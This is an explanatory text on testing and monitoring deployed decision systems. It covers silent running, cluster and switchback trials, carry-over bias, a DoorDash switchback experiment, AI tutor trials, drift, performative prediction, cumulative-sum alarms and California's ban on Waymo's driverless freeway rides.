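Zhao's six-stage ladder comes from a narrative review, and Zhao doesn't test whether systems that pass every stage do better in practice. The ladder's main use is to keep people from mistaking one kind of evidence for another, so Zhao asks researchers to state the highest stage a system has reached.

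### Advice that nobody follows

In *silent running*, the system receives live data and makes recommendations, but nobody acts on them. This reveals faults that may not show up in cleaned-up archived data, such as a blood test that arrives two hours late or a form that one ward fills in differently. Doctors can also look for dangerous recommendations and count how often the system disagrees with the staff.

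Silent running is an open-loop test, however recent the data are, so it can't show what would have happened if the staff had followed the advice. Suppose the system recommends 6 units of insulin and the doctor gives 4. The next blood sugar reading shows the effect of 4 units, and the system bases its next recommendation on a patient who received 4.

The evaluator could look only at cases where the doctor and the system agreed, but those may be the easier ones, as with past records. Silent running also can't show whether staff would come to trust the system too much or start ignoring its alerts.

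### Randomising people, sites or moments

An evaluator can measure the effects of acting by assigning policies at random. Randomising individuals gives the most comparisons, but it works badly if the same doctors treat both groups and start applying the system's advice to everyone, or if both groups compete for the same beds.

Randomising whole wards or schools avoids much of this, but people at one site tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional person adds less information. With m people per site and a correlation ρ between the outcomes of people at the same site, the number of people has to be larger by a factor of

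1 + (m − 1)ρ

If a trial randomises 20 wards of 50 patients each, and outcomes within a ward have a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 3.45. The trial's 1,000 patients then provide about as much information as 290 patients randomised individually.

A *micro-randomised trial* repeatedly randomises whether each participant receives an intervention. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes one such trial, ADAPT, which studies an app that encourages heart patients to exercise. Twice a day for about three months, the app suggests an activity with a probability of 0.5. Each patient therefore provides about 180 randomised decisions, and the researchers can compare what patients do after a suggestion with what they do without one.

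This design measures the short-term effect of one action, given how often the app sends suggestions during the trial. It doesn't directly measure the value of a whole policy, because a suggestion could increase walking this afternoon but make the patient more likely to ignore the app next month. To compare two policies over a year, the evaluator would need to assign different people to each policy and keep them on it.

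Some policies have to apply to everyone in a place at once. For example, a ride-hailing company that matches drivers with passengers across a whole city can't easily use one matching rule for half of them. According to *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024), randomising over time suits such city-wide policies. In this design, called a *switchback trial*, two policies take turns in the same place. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) gives an early example from 1941, when researchers alternated the diets of dairy cows and measured their milk.

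### When one policy inherits the other's stock

The main weakness of a switchback is *carry-over*, where one policy's actions affect results during the other policy's turn. Suppose the shop now stays open indefinitely and leftover stock never goes bad. As before, a unit costs 4 and sells for 10, and demand each day is 0, 1 or 2 units with equal chance. Policy A fills the shelf to 1 unit every morning, and policy B fills it to 2. In permanent use, A earns 4.00 a day on average and B earns 6.00, so B is better by 2.00.

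The owner tests the two policies by alternating them daily and recording each day's profit under the policy used that day. B always runs the day after A, so it usually starts with little stock. It has to buy 1.44 units on average and earns 10 − 4 × 1.44 ≈ 4.22. A starts with an average of one unit that B paid for, so it buys only 0.33 units, sells 0.78 and earns 6.44. The trial therefore makes B, the better policy, look worse than A by 2.22 a day.

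Longer blocks reduce this bias because carry-over mainly affects the start of each block, but they also leave fewer comparisons. The table shows the results for a 16-week trial. The last column gives the number of standard errors that a 95% interval extends on each side of the estimate. This number is higher when there are few pairs of blocks for estimating the effect of chance.

| Block length | Average measured difference (B − A) | Pairs of blocks | Standard errors on each side |
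|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | −2.22 | 56 | 2.0 |
| 7 days | 1.10 | 8 | 2.4 |
| 14 days | 1.55 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 28 days | 1.77 | 2 | 12.7 |

With 28-day blocks, the bias is small, but the interval would be too wide to be useful. A month of bad weather could also fall entirely within one policy's block.

The owner can get a more accurate measurement by discarding the start of each block, called the *burn-in period*. With 7-day blocks, dropping the first day raises the average measured difference from 1.10 to 1.80, and dropping the first two raises it to 1.92. It also helps to charge each day for the units sold that day instead of the units bought. Even daily switching then gives a measured difference of 1.33, which at least has the right sign.

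*Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* proves that, when carry-over fades gradually, the error of a standard switchback shrinks no faster than the cube root of the trial's length grows. Halving the error therefore requires a trial at least eight times as long, though burn-in periods can improve this rate. Blocks that are too long can waste much of the data. In *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020) give the example of using hour-long blocks to measure an effect that lasts one minute.

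Carry-over can overstate a better policy's benefit as well as understate it. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control*, studied products that share a warehouse. If a new forecasting method corrects a tendency to underestimate demand, a switchback usually understates its benefit, as in the shop. Assigning each product permanently to one method overstates the benefit, because products on the new method take space from the others. If the new method only makes forecasts less erratic, switchbacks tend to overstate its benefit, while assigning whole products gives roughly the right answer when there are many products.

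### A learned policy at DoorDash

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (Wu, Hou and Xie, 2026) reports a completed switchback experiment at the food-delivery company DoorDash. An existing program assigns orders to couriers, balancing fast delivery against batching, in which one courier carries several orders. About every 20 seconds, a learned policy adjusts the weight the program gives to speed at each store by up to 20% in either direction.

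The trial covered about 4,000 regions for two weeks. Every two hours, it randomly assigned about half the regions to the learned policy and the rest to the usual fixed weight. This gave roughly 670,000 combinations of region and period, so the trial didn't have the shop's problem of too few blocks.

| Measure | With the fixed weight | Estimated change | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders delivered in batches | 47.5% | +0.50 points | under 0.001 |
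| Courier time per order | 1,163 seconds | −1.3 seconds | 0.019 |
| Courier's wait at the store | 277 seconds | −0.9 seconds | 0.004 |
| Total delivery time | 1,956 seconds | +1.0 seconds | 0.26 |
| Orders over 20 minutes late | 2.09% | −0.01 points | 0.24 |

The policy saved about 0.1% of courier time, which could matter to a company of this size but would be undetectable without a large trial. The change in delivery time wasn't statistically significant, but its p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.7 to 2.7 seconds, which rules out a noticeable slowdown for the average customer. Wu and colleagues also report slightly fewer late orders at dinner (p = 0.040), but this was one of ten comparisons and could easily be due to chance.

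Carry-over is a concern here too, because an average delivery takes 33 minutes and many couriers start each two-hour period still carrying orders assigned under the previous policy. Neighbouring regions may also share couriers. Wu and colleagues monitored carry-over but don't report its size. Comparing the first and second hours of each period would be a simple check.

Other companies have used weaker designs. *ORPR* (2025) describes a 30-day test of a stock-ordering model at the Chinese retailer JD.com in September 2025. The researchers matched products under the model with others of similar demand and turnover, so any other difference between the two groups could have affected the result. At Alibaba, *DeepStock* (2026) compared the learned policy's actual results in April 2025 with a calculation of what the old algorithm would have done. Stock sold one to two days faster with no noticeable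 change in shortages, but this finding depends on the calculation being right. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found few documented cases of live use, because many papers described as "real-world" report only simulations or tests on past data.

### AI tutors in different classrooms

The results of a well-run trial may not apply elsewhere. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in 12 schools in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms. Half the classrooms in each school and grade were randomly assigned to use a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini in half their lessons for eight weeks. Teachers prepared the lessons and led a discussion after students had worked with the tutor in pairs. An outside firm wrote and ran the tests.

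Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Students who started with stronger mathematics skills gained more.

Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, found the opposite at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. The trial randomised 30 instructors, who taught 2,379 students. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to a tutor based on GPT-4o lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in online course activities by 0.90 standard deviations. Across all courses, the estimated fall in grades was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not significant at the 5% level.

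These results are hard to attribute to tutoring. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the tutor. Only two instructors ended the term with it set to guide students towards an answer instead of giving one immediately. If the whole effect came from students who used the tutor, their grades must have fallen by an average of 1.9 standard deviations (0.29 / 0.15), enough to move a median student to the bottom 3%, which seems implausible. Access may have changed how instructors taught or how other students behaved, or the two groups of instructors may have differed by chance. In Sierra Leone, 69% of students used the tutor for at least the intended 12 hours, and the same kind of calculation gives a believable gain of 0.38 standard deviations for those students.

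In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let instructors design AI tools for their own classes, including practice tutors and role-playing exercises. Exam scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations with each class counted equally (interval 0.02 to 0.51). Most of the exams were supervised and on paper, so students couldn't get help from AI during them.

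Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the instructors' control over the design. That is plausible, but they didn't compare instructors' designs with a standard tool, and the Maryland instructors could also choose the tutor's materials and mode. The trials differ in subject, software, student use and method of assessment, so they can't show which difference matters most. Before using one of these results, a school should check whether its teachers and students would use the system in a similar way.

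### Why a good result expires

A trial result may stop holding even in the same place, for example because the mix of cases drifts. Suppose a treatment system raises recovery by 6 percentage points among patients with mild illness but lowers it by 2 points among those with severe illness. If 75% of the patients in the trial have mild illness, the average gain is 4 points. If a nearby clinic closes and that share falls to 25%, the average gain is zero, although the system and its effect on each group haven't changed. An evaluator who reported the groups separately can calculate the new average as soon as the new patients arrive.

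Drift in the effects of actions is harder to detect. If bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic, the same dose cures fewer patients of the same kind. The patients' records may look the same as before, so the evaluator needs new outcome data to notice the change.

Other people and programs can also change in response to the system. Opponents can learn to exploit it, and Trivedi and colleagues describe organisations that rewrite their rules and users who lose skills they no longer practise. They also note that these changes happen at different speeds, since a company can update software in days while people and institutions may take months or years to change. A two-week trial will therefore miss many of these changes.

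### When a forecast changes the outcome

A system's own use can change the data on which its developers retrain and judge it. Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this a general mathematical form. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results when people use a model with parameters θ. A model θ* is *performatively stable* if

θ* = the θ that minimises E[loss(θ; z)], with z drawn from D(θ*)

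In other words, developers who retrain the model on the data it helped to produce get the same model back.

For example, suppose 30% of the patients on a ward get worse overnight when there are no forecasts. A hospital then introduces a model that forecasts each patient's risk. Nurses watch patients more closely when the forecast is higher, so a forecast of f reduces the share who get worse to 30% − f/2. The patients are otherwise alike, and each retraining sets the forecast to the latest observed share:

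| Round | Forecast | Patients who get worse |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model | none | 30% |
| 1 | 30% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | 22.5% |
| 3 | 22.5% | 18.8% |
| 4 | 18.8% | 20.6% |
| Stable point | 20% | 20% |

In round 1, the forecast is twice the actual rate, so a monitor that checks only accuracy would raise an alarm. The forecast is too high because using it halved the number of patients who got worse. Retraining makes the model more accurate but leaves patients worse off. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) separates the effect of introducing a model from the effect of retraining it. Here, introducing the model lowers the share of patients who get worse by 15 percentage points, and retraining it raises that share by 7.5 points.

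A stable model also doesn't necessarily have the smallest error. Forecasting 20% gives an average squared error of 0.160 per patient. Forecasting 27.5% would be too high, but it would reduce the error to 0.149 because fewer patients would get worse and the outcomes would be easier to predict.

Retraining doesn't always converge. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) gives the condition under which it must converge to a single stable point, ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the data. With squared error, the condition is that a one-point change in the forecast moves the outcome by less than one point. On the ward, it moves the outcome by half a point. If it moved the outcome by 1.5 points, a forecast of 30% would prevent every case, the retrained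 model would forecast 0%, and the rate would return to 30%. The forecasts would keep alternating between 30% and 0%.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proved that retraining can converge even when the model's influence is strong, if part of what it predicts doesn't depend on the model and the developers suitably limit how far the model can adjust. This result makes unstable retraining less of a worry, but convergence doesn't guarantee a good outcome for patients.

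### Monitoring before the outcomes arrive

Final outcomes may take months to appear, so monitoring has to start with earlier signals. An evaluator can track the situations the system encounters, the actions it chooses, how often staff overrule it, and surrogate outcomes such as blood sugar. DoorDash, for instance, plots the daily distribution of the policy's choices and of courier supply. A change in both may mean the market has changed, while a change in the choices alone may point to a software fault.

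These signs don't show whether the system is doing harm. In *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) propose combining an alarm for unfamiliar inputs with information about the system's internal workings that helps a person decide whether to take over. They caution that an alarm for every kind of unfamiliar input would often go off in situations that a good system can handle. They haven't tested the framework in operation.

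The evaluator can check whether the system still helps by keeping a small, randomly chosen group on the old policy. Suppose an insulin system keeps blood sugar in the target range 71% of the time, compared with 66% under the hospital's protocol. In winter, the system's figure falls to 66%. If the protocol's figure has fallen to 61%, the winter patients are probably harder to treat and the system is as useful as before. If the protocol's figure is still 66%, the system no longer has an advantage.

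With 1,000 stays a month, 100 of them under the protocol, and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between stays, the monthly difference has a standard error of 2.1 points. The evaluator could usually see a 5-point advantage within a month or two, but would need about 18 months of data before a 1-point advantage was twice its standard error. Patients in the comparison group also miss any benefit of the new system. If staff get out of practice because the system makes most decisions, results under the old protocol will get worse, which makes the system look better than it is.

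The evaluator also has to decide how large a change should trigger an alarm. One method, the *cumulative sum*, adds up small disappointments instead of judging each day alone. If xₜ is today's result, μ the expected result and σ its standard error, then

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + (μ − xₜ)/σ − 0.5)

and the alarm goes off when Cₜ exceeds a limit such as 5. The table compares this with two simpler rules, assuming independent, normally distributed daily results:

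| Rule for an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a lasting fall of one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One day at least 2 standard errors low | 44 days | 6 days |
| One day at least 3 standard errors low | 741 days | 44 days |
| Cumulative sum above 5 | about 930 days | about 10 days |

If each false alarm leads to a review that costs $5,000, the 2-standard-error rule costs about $41,000 a year and the cumulative sum about $2,000. The cumulative sum takes four more days to detect the fall, but the savings justify the delay unless it is very dangerous. If a hospital monitors 20 independent indicators, even the 3-standard-error rule would give a false alarm about every five weeks.

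Zhao says that significant drift should lead to a review, a return to the earlier system or a new prospective test. The hospital should decide in advance which response each sign requires, because staff may otherwise find reasons to continue. For the insulin system, the rules might be:

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| An alarm on blood sugar or on the number of overruled doses | Review recent cases while the system continues |
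| No clear advantage over the comparison group for six months | Run a new trial |
| A new model version or a new type of glucose sensor | Repeat the simulator tests and silent running |
| A dangerous dose caused by a fault that could recur | Stop using the system for the affected patients at once |

### Waymo's return to the freeway

California's decision to bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways shows how a regulator can act on early signs, before anyone gets hurt, and why a repair needs its own test. In May 2026, Waymo paused freeway rides after its cars had entered construction zones. In June, it recalled more than 3,800 cars. The recall report described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones, according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The cars returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo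 is pausing all freeway rides*.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. The department called the cars' freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

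Waymo's low rate of injury crashes, measured on other roads, was little help in judging this risk. A car that enters a work zone may miss the workers many times before it hits one, so injury statistics would have shown the danger only after people were hurt. The company called the episodes largely isolated, and outsiders can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many closures its cars passed correctly. But the same kind of mistake happened again after a repair that was supposed to prevent it, which is good evidence that the repair was inadequate, even if the failure rate was low.

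The restriction also applied only to driverless operation on freeways. Waymo's cars still carry passengers on city streets, and the company still tests on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

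The reports don't give a numerical standard for that evidence. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 300 independent closures without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its cars mishandle fewer than 1% of them. Three cars that pass the same closure shouldn't count as three independent successes, since on 5 November three cars made the same mistake together. The closures should also include layouts that the developers haven't used to design or check the repair.
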